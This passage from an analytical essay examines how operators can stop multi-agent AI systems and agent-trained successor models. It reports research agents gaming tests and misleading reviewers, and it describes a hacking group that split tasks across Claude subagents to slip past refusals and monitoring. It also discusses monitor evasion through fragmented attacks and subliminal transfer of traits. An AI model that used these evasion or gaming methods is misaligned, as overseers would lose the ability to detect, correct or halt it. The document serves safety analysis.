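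For the shop, a realistic drill could use 84 harmless agents, a script scheduled to start an hour later and one agent that runs on a different provider's model. The person on call would receive an ambiguous alert, and an observer would record when that person decides to stop the job, when the order goes out, when the last agent halts and when somebody finds the script. A drill that began with the order would measure only the part that Control Room has already made fast. The drill should come without warning, and some of the alerts should turn out to be false, because staff who know that every alert in a drill is a real emergency will decide much faster than the staff on 27 June, who had to judge an odd but apparently minor alert on a Saturday.

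## When the subagent is a newly trained model

One of the shop's 84 subagents is training a model to sort error reports. Suppose it downloads a small open-weight model, adjusts the weights using old reports and runs the result on the shop's server. If the operator then cuts all 84 subagents off from the AI company's models, the new model will keep sorting reports, because it doesn't depend on that company.

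### How a successor differs from an ordinary subagent

An ordinary subagent is an existing model with new instructions, and it can't decide anything once it loses access to that model. A successor model is a file of weights that anyone with a copy can run, even if the agent that made it has stopped working. Training runs also save checkpoints. A run that saves one every ten minutes for five hours leaves 30 files, many of which would work as models. To stop the work completely, an operator has to end the training run, halt every running copy and make sure nothing starts a saved checkpoint later. In July, OpenAI missed a checkpoint that was still running.

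An operator can tell a successor that stop orders take priority, as with any subagent, but how closely the successor follows instructions depends on its training. If every example in the training data shows an agent finishing its task, training may accidentally teach the successor to finish even when told to stop. Tests of how the original model responds to stop orders are weak evidence about the successor, because its weights are different.

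### One training run, step by step

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 almost all the work of training other models. Each agent had to reduce one of ten known faults in a small open-weight model. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

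An agent began by reading a survey of earlier research and checking how the other agents' methods had scored. It proposed a method and described it in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. It then wrote the training code, built the data and chose the objective, the rule that determines which behaviour the training reinforces. Two AI monitors read the code, one to check that the method did not use test data or copy a stronger model's outputs, and the other to check that the code matched the paper. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The code and score went to a forum where the other agents could build on them.

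| Step | Who did it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the fault and the tests | Researchers | Researchers |
| Proposing a method | Agent | Nobody |
| Writing the data, objective and code | Agent | AI monitors |
| Launching the run | Agent | Nobody, once the monitors had approved the code |
| Scoring the trained model | Separate program | Fixed pass marks for general ability |
| Passing the code to other agents | Software | Nobody |
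| Choosing the final method | Researchers, from the top of the agents' ranking | A test that the agents never saw |

People made decisions at the beginning and the end, but no one had to approve individual runs. Requiring approval would have been slow, with 1,601 methods across all the runs. This arrangement is sensible for small research models that nobody deploys, but it would be much riskier for a model that is deployed right after training.

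The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the unseen tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But none of the ten faults is a failure to stop when ordered. Power seeking comes closest, and the tests for it cover behaviour such as covert acquisition of resources. The scoring program rejected methods that damaged a model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but a method that made a model less willing to stop could still have passed. This is a realistic concern, because Chen and colleagues point out that reducing one fault can worsen another.

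Choosing the highest-scoring model can make this worse. Suppose an agent produces 50 candidates and five of them tend to ignore stop orders. If that tendency is unrelated to the score, there is a 10% chance that one of the five scores highest. But training that makes a model persist with hard tasks might also make it ignore interruptions. If scores are normally distributed and those five score one standard deviation higher on average, the chance rises to about 47%. The remedy is to run a stop test before comparing scores and discard the candidates that fail, just as the experiment discarded models that had lost general ability.

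Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to an agent training its own successor, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. In around 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, the best of which used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for such a small dataset, although the checkpoint had already received some alignment training and the audit covered only the ten faults.

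Another monitor searched the agents' records after each run and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one group. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Training data that imitates the test would be a particular problem for stop orders, because a successor could learn to obey the exact wording in the test and still ignore the same order in other words.

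### How much AI research agents already lead

The best-known measure of this work is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the company's AI research and development from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous), using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

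In August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the work, and people were closely directing most of the rest. The index covers research and development in general, so it doesn't show how many training runs agents launch or how many of those a person approves first. Supervision could mean reading every command or checking the results the next morning, and the difference matters a great deal for shutdown.

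Anthropic also compiled the index itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and breadth of questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

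METR later had much better access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.) Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably explains most of the current acceleration, but staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone.

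Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right, since individual productivity is different from overall progress. But the gap is a good reason not to estimate the pace of automation from what employees say about their own work.

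Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Successors made by agents alone therefore seem uncommon among Anthropic's main models, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Less important training runs, like the shop's, could be far more common.

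New models also arrive quickly. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If testing a model's response to stop orders took three months, Anthropic could have a newer model in use before the results were ready.

### Traits that pass through training data

When an agent writes training data for a successor, a reviewer can read the data and remove anything that encourages the successor to ignore stop orders. But Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this may not be enough. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They called this subliminal learning.

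They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment as well as harmless preferences. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, the general-purpose models that developers start from before further training.

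Given this last result, the shop's subagent probably wouldn't pass on traits this way, because it runs on an AI company's model and trains an open-weight model from another developer. But an agent at an AI company may well help train a new version of its own model. If the agent has a slight tendency to finish tasks after a stop order, ordinary-looking training data could carry that tendency into the new version, even if the agent didn't intend this and no reviewer could see the tendency in the data.

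The evidence has since become less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that needs little compute because it leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, training that adjusts all the weights should be safer. But an agent acting by itself is most likely to launch runs that need little compute, and LoRA is popular for them. The explanation is also hard to check for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

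Liking cats is also a simpler trait than ignoring stop orders, which depends heavily on the situation and the wording. To test the second trait, researchers could instruct a model to ignore stop orders, have it write unrelated code, and train a fresh copy on that code. They would then send stop orders in several wordings to both the trained copy and an untrained one, and repeat the experiment with LoRA and with full training.

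Chen and colleagues banned copying a stronger model's outputs so that the scores would be fair. The ban would also reduce this risk, but some would remain because 74% of the methods used text that the target model had generated itself, which could reinforce whatever tendencies it already had.

### Exact copies and the agent's own alignment problem

Thornley proposes that developers train agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, and he makes a good argument that these agents are unlikely to use training to get around a shutdown. Such an agent can still prefer one outcome to another when both involve the same running time, so it can be useful. But it won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely.

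If an agent that is neutral about shutdown creates subagents by copying itself, they have the same weights and are neutral too. To create one that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change the weights without ruining the model's abilities, which would probably take a training run. People can watch for training runs more easily than for every possible kind of shutdown resistance. Because the agent won't use resources to avoid shutdown, it also has no reason to make the effort to hide a run.

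Thornley adds, following the legal scholar Peter Salib, that the agent would face its own alignment problem. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib argues that an AI system has much the same reason as people to be wary of building a more capable one, since the new system might not share its goals. An agent that doesn't know how to align a successor would take a serious risk by building one.

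The copying argument is only partly reassuring for ordinary orchestration. Most subagents have the same weights as their parent but different instructions, and changing the instructions was enough to change how GPT-5 responded to shutdown. Thornley's agents are supposed to stay neutral whatever they are asked to do, so the argument is strongest for agents trained that way.

It is much weaker when training a model is the assigned task. The agent then has permission to change the weights, and a training run no longer stands out. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one extra half-hour run on a single processor would have been easy to miss among more than a thousand. A monitor can still usefully compare each run with the approved code, but it has only the code and the data to check, and subliminal learning suggests that these don't always reveal what the model will learn.

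Neutrality doesn't help much here either. An agent with no preference about its own shutdown has no particular reason to make its successor shutdownable, just as the agent that Soares and colleagues studied had no reason to add a stop function to its machines. Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents.

Salib's argument is about what an agent would choose to do, but an agent with a training task has been told to build a successor. Its developers may also give it much of what it needs to control the result. Chen and colleagues gave their agents tests, scores and hundreds of attempts, and the agents reduced every fault they could measure. An agent with its own goals could use similar tools to give a successor those goals, if it could build a test for them and avoid the monitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the related worry that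 AI systems doing research could poison the training of later models.

A successor could also accidentally become hard to stop. Salib's argument is a reason to expect less sabotage, but the difficulty of alignment it relies on makes such accidents more likely, because an agent that can't reliably control what its successor learns can't reliably make it shutdownable.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider such mistakes in a series of models where each helps to align the next. They worry that the research will look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so everyone wrongly believes that the next model is safe. They think this is most likely for research tasks where the quality of the work is hard to judge. They set aside sabotage and cases where the researchers know they have failed.

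It is easy to measure whether a model stops after a clear order to shut down, but harder to measure whether it would leave work running elsewhere because it expects such an order. That behaviour may appear only in jobs that last for days. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of losing some part of its shutdownability, and tests catch four out of five such losses. The chance of an undetected loss is then 1% per model, or about 10% over ten models. But if the losses appear only in long jobs and the tests never cover those, the tests will miss every loss, and the chance of at least one undetected loss in ten models rises to about 40%.

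A person should therefore approve a successor before it starts work, even if agents have handled every earlier step. The approval should depend on stop tests that the training agent has never seen and that include long jobs with subagents. If the model obeys all 300 independent stop orders in a set of short tests, the shop can be 95% confident that it ignores fewer than 1% of such orders. The shop could run those tests on its error-sorting model in an afternoon.

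## Whether divided systems are easier to inspect than single agents

The shop can test one small model in an afternoon, but it also has to monitor the 84 subagents that are moving its payment code. So far, dividing the job has mostly made it harder to supervise. Some researchers expect division to make supervision easier, because a system of many small parts may be easier to inspect than one agent that does everything. If so, operators would notice trouble sooner, which would partly offset the difficulty of stopping orchestrated systems.

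### The case for dividing the work

The fullest version of this argument, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates today's agents. It proposes that people could get what they want from advanced AI through many separate services, each with a bounded task, without building a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own. Drexler expects the inside of each service to stay opaque, but people choose what information each service receives and can monitor what passes between services. He thinks this gives them substantial understanding and control of the whole system.

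The argument relies on the fact that a part can't use or pass on information it never had. If the shop's refunds subagent never receives customers' card numbers, it can't send them to anyone, even in a secret code. Another subagent that gets all its information from the refunds subagent can't send them either.

An operator can also learn a lot from which services a system uses. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. Nobody would be surprised if it used a service for preparing food, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning. The operator wouldn't need to know how either service works.

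Division also makes checks easier to arrange. Developers can test each part separately, and they can have independent systems review a plan or look for ways to break it. They can restart a part from a saved state, so that it keeps no memory of its last task.

In a later essay, Drexler applies these ideas to language models and calls the result an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. The plan has to exist in a form that other parts can act on, whereas a single agent's plan might be unreadable and in effect secret. People can also reject a plan simply because it is poorly explained. The researcher known as davidad took up the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and he considers his later programme, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture too.

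Dividing the job among subagents would appeal to the shop because a developer who wonders why the refunds code changed could start with one subagent's instructions and report, instead of searching a record of the entire job.

### How much of the case applies to current systems

Drexler compared divided systems with an imagined agent that might keep its plans to itself. The single agents companies use now are more open. A coding agent that did the whole payment job alone would also write out its plan and commands, usually with some of its reasoning, and the software would record them. Readable text is therefore less of an advantage for divided systems than it seemed in 2019.

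Messages between agents also leave a lot out. An orchestrator may write "retry the failed refunds" without explaining why, and a stated reason can be misleading. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. About 44% came from the design of the system, 32% from breakdowns between agents and 24% from poor checking of the result. The largest type of breakdown between agents, at 13.2% of all failures, was an action that didn't match the agent's own reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have misunderstood what the agent did.

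Training could make the messages harder to read. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that training agents to cooperate using limited text rewards brief messages, which people may struggle to interpret. If developers also use a model to detect and penalise bad behaviour, agents may learn to hide it instead. Both are predictions that follow from how training works, not measurements.

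The parts are not simple, either. In his 2019 report, Drexler says that a system for translating languages will reliably lack the ability to guide a vehicle, so people can predict a lot about it from its purpose. This doesn't hold for subagents that run on general-purpose language models, such as the shop's refunds subagent, which could also write malware or plan a training run. Drexler accepts in a later essay that a large, arbitrarily capable model could fill any role in an open agency. In a note, he describes agents built from language models as opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. By that description, the payment job seems closer to 84 of the agents he wanted to avoid than to an open agency.

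Limits on access are the most durable advantage of divided systems, because they work however capable or secretive the model is. A subagent without a login for the refunds database can't change the data with a cleverer script unless it finds another way in. But the operator has to set these limits, because current products give subagents broad access by default. The operator can also choose whether subagents have short memories.

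Having one part of a system check another helps, but only to a limited extent. Cemri and colleagues generally found fewer failures in systems with a separate verifier, and adding a check against the overall goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6%. But many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, even when they were told to review it thoroughly. One chess program passed review although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and its bugs made it unusable.

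*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. Drexler considers diversity essential for independent checks, but a subagent usually runs on its parent's model and may miss the same errors. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, which is sensible but still unusual.

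People also can't read everything these systems write. Six experts working with Cemri developed a list of failure types from 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Each expert spent over 20 hours on this. Even if no two experts read the same run, that is about 48 minutes per run, or roughly 300 lines a minute, so they must have been skimming. METR had the same difficulty with the July transcripts and gave most of the analysis to AI agents.

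A catalogue of known failures can help reviewers decide where to look. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer one, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs. Anyone building a monitor would need that rate to avoid false alarms. The paper also warns that someone could use the catalogue to add superficial monitoring and make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

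### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Even a perfect inspection of every part could miss a danger in the whole system. Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. For example, the two agents that Agrawal and colleagues studied each wait for approval when alone but may not when together.

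In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. Anderson explains that the hackers had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and passed these to other Claude subagents. This got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

The case also shows a drawback of giving each subagent little information. The subagent has less to misuse, but it is also less likely to realise that it is helping with something harmful. If the shop's orchestrator splits a fraudulent refund scheme into a spreadsheet formula, a database query and a scheduled script, a subagent that sees only the formula has no reason to object. A single agent doing the whole job would at least have the information it needed to refuse.

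*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the monitor's side of this problem. A monitor that reads each subagent's record separately is like one that reads a single agent's messages one at a time. The harmful goal may not show in any single record, even if it is clear from all of them together. A company can combine records only from agents it controls, so the shop can't read those of its payment provider's agents.

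Splitting up a task doesn't always defeat separate monitors, however. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) tested a standard detector on attacks divided into fragments. The score measured how often the detector ranked an attack as more suspicious than a harmless case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With simple splitting, the detector still scored 0.82 to 0.84, because the fragments contained suspicious content. When the researchers made each fragment look harmless, detection fell to chance, and joining the fragments into one text didn't help. Only a method that looked for coordination across fragments detected these attacks, with a score of 1. That score shows that the fragments together contained enough information to reveal the attacks, but not that a real monitor could find it, because in at least some of these tests the researchers had planted a marker identifying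 which fragments belonged together.

Drexler anticipated part of this when he wrote that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thought developers could avoid such designs more easily than they could control an agent that rewrites itself. He may well be right, but this is less helpful to an operator whose agents decide during the job how to divide the work, because no developer has reviewed the combination they choose. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed.

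### Three different comparisons

Whether a divided system is easier to inspect depends on what stays the same in the comparison. Drexler mainly asks which is safer and easier to understand when one agent and a set of services can do the same things. For the shop, the task stays the same, because it has to move the payment code either way. For a safety team, the hours available for review are usually fixed.

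A divided system can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave groups of agents and single agents the same consultancy and software tasks. On average, the groups scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, and human raters also judged their proposals less ethical. Single agents refused more often, but this didn't fully explain the difference, because the work they produced was also less harmful.

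The groups and single models did the same tasks, but they were not matched for capability, and the groups were more effective. An equally effective single model might have been just as unethical. The experiment also measured how the systems behaved, not how easily a reviewer could notice the bad behaviour.

The difference in capability doesn't always appear. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents for the same amount of generated text. At least for that kind of task, a reviewer would have about as much to read from a group as from an equally capable single agent.

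Suppose one agent produces 840 pages of commands, code changes and reasoning while moving the payment code. If 84 subagents do the same work, each produces ten of those pages plus a hand-off page with its instructions and report, for a total of 924 pages. A reviewer has time to read 84 pages in either case. Suppose also that the record contains one serious fault, such as a script that would keep retrying refunds after a stop order, and that the reviewer will recognise it on sight.

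| What the reviewer reads | Chance of finding the fault, one agent | Chance of finding the fault, 84 subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 84 random pages; one page shows the fault | 10% | 9% |
| 84 random pages; the fault is clear only from two pages together | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All 84 hand-off pages | No such pages | The chance that a hand-off page reveals the fault |
| All pages from the seven subagents with access to refunds | No such division | 100%, if the fault needs that access and one page shows it |

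If the reviewer reads pages at random, dividing the work makes inspection slightly worse because it adds pages. The gap grows if subagents repeat work. If each fills five more pages reading files that the orchestrator has already read, the reviewer's chance of finding a fault on one page falls to about 6%.

Reading the hand-off pages is better than reading at random if a reviewer can find more than about one fault in ten there. In the failures Cemri and colleagues studied, breakdowns between agents caused about 19%, not counting mismatches between reasoning and action. As a rough guess, if the reviewer could find all of these in the hand-off pages and nothing else, they would find 19% of faults, nearly twice as many as by reading the single agent's record at random. But these were mostly ordinary mistakes, and a subagent that wanted to hide something would keep it out of its report.

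The last row shows the largest gain, and it comes from limiting access. The seven subagents that can reach the refunds database produce 77 pages, so the reviewer can read everything they did. Searching the single agent's record for database commands would also reduce the reading, but it might miss commands inside a script. The advantage disappears if all 84 subagents have the refunds login, because the reviewer can't rule any of them out.

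Dividing the work hinders inspection most when a fault depends on two steps. A reviewer who reads 84 consecutive pages of the single agent's record has about a 10% chance of seeing both steps if they are on neighbouring pages. If the steps belong to two different subagents, a reviewer who reads the full records of seven randomly chosen subagents has only about a 0.6% chance of seeing both. Searching for connections between subagents would raise that chance, but only if the reviewer knew what to look for.

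### What experiments have measured

Few experiments compare the two kinds of system directly. The study by Cemri and colleagues covers only multi-agent systems, so it can't show whether single agents would have failed less often or more visibly. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A language model did most of the labelling, with 94% accuracy measured against human experts.

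Chen and colleagues come closer, because one of the three systems in their study of failure logs was a single agent, SWE-Agent. They treated its separate functions, such as planning and using tools, as components. These are the results for their main method, which had full logs and the correct answer to each task:

| System | Failures studied | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
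| Captain-Agent (multi-agent) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (multi-agent) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The scores are almost the same. With only 44 failures from SWE-Agent, its score of 63.6% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also differed: SWE-Agent fixed software bugs, while the two multi-agent systems answered general questions. When a model read the logs one step at a time, it found the right step in 7% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with more than 20% for each multi-agent system. When it read the whole log at once, it did slightly better on SWE-Agent's failures than on the others. These results give little support to the idea that faults are easier to find in either kind of system.

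Low scores may also partly reflect how researchers mark the answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, so a benchmark that accepts only one will count reasonable answers as wrong. Models did well when the researchers accepted several causes and let each model answer repeatedly. A list of plausible causes helps a developer find things to fix, but it is less useful to an operator who has to decide which agent to stop.

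*Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) compares how well a monitor detects attacks by single agents and by teams. A single agent or a team carries out the same hidden side task while doing its normal work. A monitor reads the completed records and scores how suspicious they look from 0 to 10. For teams, it reads either one agent's record at a time or all the records together. An attack counts as hidden only if it succeeds and every agent's median score over 12 readings stays below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the monitor would raise false alarms 2% of the time.

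The paper treats reading each agent's records separately as the more realistic condition, because a monitor at a large AI company probably couldn't work out which agents were working together and then read all their records. This is less of a problem with declared subagents, since the software can record who started them. The monitor also doesn't see the agents' reasoning or the messages they send each other. The experiment therefore tests whether a monitor can spot trouble from actions, without the readable messages that much of Drexler's case depends on.

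### Inspecting a system and stopping it

Being able to read what a system does is different from being able to stop it. The shop's nightly ledger comparison might be twenty lines of clear code, but it would still run at 2 a.m. unless someone removed it from the schedule. The agents in July left tens of thousands of readable messages, but this did not stop them. An operator can halt a model that nobody understands by switching off the only server it runs on, as long as the model hasn't started anything elsewhere.

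Inspection can show the operator that a stop is necessary and what it has to cover. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew about the improvised message board and let the evaluation continue, so better inspection alone would not have been enough. To find what a stop has to cover, a list of running agents, scheduled jobs and training runs is more useful than a transcript. The payment job has 87 such items, which would fit on about three pages at 30 to a page, so a reviewer with time for 84 pages should read the list first.

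Some measures that make a system easier to inspect also make it harder to stop. Independent checks work better when the models come from different companies, but the operator then has to cut off access at each company. Splitting a task into smaller parts gives each subagent less access and a shorter record, but it creates more subagents for a stop order to reach. The shop could avoid some of this by limiting a second company's model to reading the records, with no tools and no ability to start anything. If that reviewer missed a stop order, it might waste some computing time, but it couldn't issue refunds.

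## The economic pressure towards autonomous subagents

The shop could avoid many of these difficulties by giving the payment job to a single agent, or by having a person approve every subagent before it starts, but companies have commercial reasons to do neither. The reasons for dropping human approval apply almost everywhere, while whether it makes sense to divide the work depends heavily on the task.

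### What delegation buys

Delegation saves time when parts of a job can run at the same time. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a coding session in which three subagents took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. They ran in parallel, so the wait was about 12 minutes instead of about 25.

Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, thinks a clean context is the larger benefit. A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment, and irrelevant text makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters. A subagent returns only a report, so the material it reads and its failed attempts stay out of the orchestrator's context. Twice in Garg's session, however, a simple status check copied a subagent's whole transcript into the orchestrator's context. That added tens of thousands of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write, and that companies usually pay for), which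 stayed in the context for every later step.

A company can also save money by running the simple parts of a task on cheaper models. A developer who doesn't have to watch each step can do something else, and the time saved may be worth more than the computing costs.

### Measured gains and losses

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gave early evidence for dividing work among agents. It reported that Claude Opus 4 directing a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

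The group also used far more computing. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. A single agent with four times the token budget might have closed much of the gap, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it would. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems at the time, because fewer of its parts can run in parallel.

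Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison. The team, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from three companies, alone and in four kinds of group, and allowed groups and single agents the same total number of steps. These are the groups' average scores relative to a single agent's on five of the six benchmarks:

| Task | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
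|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Groups did well at financial analysis because their members could search different sources at once, but the steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and left the crafting to a third, the only one whose work was necessary.

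The result for software bugs matters most for the shop. Groups generally did worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because coordination hurt performance more than it helped. Models have improved a lot since, so single agents will now exceed that level on more tasks, although companies also give better agents harder work.

These results have limits. Each bug-fixing score comes from only 20 tasks, and Kim and colleagues' fitted formula explains just over a third of the variation in performance, though it picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-back cases. The main measure was accuracy, and a company in a hurry might accept a slightly worse result from a group if it came sooner. A fixed budget also leaves each member of a group with less for its own part of the task, which a company could fix by paying for a larger budget.

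More recent work suggests that one agent can often replace a group. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested a single agent that chooses from a library of skills instead of handing work to specialised agents. The single agent performed nearly as well as groups while using far fewer tokens and taking less time. But once the library passed a certain size, the agent increasingly chose the wrong skill, especially when skills were similar. Organising the skills into a hierarchy helped.

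Splitting work too finely also means that each subagent has to learn the same things. Two of Garg's subagents worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its structure and testing conventions first. If understanding the shop's payment code took 30,000 tokens of reading, all 84 subagents together would read about 2.5 million tokens. Even on a model that costs a fifth as much per token, that would cost about 17 times as much as having the orchestrator's model read the code once. Garg now prefers two to four subagents at a time, and keeps tasks together when they need the same knowledge.

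### The price of approval

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the general argument for removing people from decisions. A tool AI only gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because people want results more than advice, and because having a person approve each step slows everything down. He also argues that agents will become more intelligent, since a system that can choose what to learn from and how long to compute will learn more efficiently.

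A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a good plan would include. The AI itself is one of the most useful resources its owner has, so a tool AI that looks for the best plan will tend to propose using itself as an agent. A developer who asks a current model only for a plan to move the payment code could easily get one that includes subagents.

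Gwern's point about delay rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the total time and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If the person takes half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes.

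A person who spends two minutes on each of the 84 delegations in the shop's payment job would need 168 minutes to approve them all. If the agents need another 72 minutes and wait during each approval, the job takes four hours and $h$ is 0.7. A model ten times as fast would cut the job to about 175 minutes, while dropping the approvals would cut it to 72 minutes with the existing model. Approval is therefore the first thing a firm will be tempted to remove, and the temptation grows as models get faster. Some agents could work while the person reads, but the job would still take at least the 168 minutes that one person needs for the approvals.

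A person who approved 84 delegations a day would also rarely find an illegitimate one. At the rate in the earlier invented example, ten in a million, they would see one about every five years. They would catch ordinary mistakes more often, but human checks can also make results worse. Gwern describes chess games in which people played with help from programs. As the programs improved, the people's own mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided who lost.

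A firm doesn't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing:

| What the person approves | Decisions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every delegation | 84 | 168 minutes |
| Each parent's batch of four | 21 | 42 minutes |
| The orchestrator's own four delegations | 4 | 8 minutes |
| The overall plan | 1 | 2 minutes |

A reviewer would probably need more than two minutes to read a batch or a plan properly. These cheaper options also miss decisions the agents make later, such as scheduling the nightly ledger comparison.

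Garg considered making the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for approval, but abandoned the idea. There was no evidence that bad plans were getting through, and Garg expected to soon start approving plans without paying attention. Garg instead required confirmation only when a batch is large or when it is unclear which agent owns a file. This is reasonable for one developer with four subagents. But because every parent in the shop's job starts only four subagents, a rule based on batch size could let the job grow to 84 without any confirmation.

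### The cost of monitoring

Automatic monitoring is the main alternative to approval. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, with the overhead varying substantially between kinds of work.

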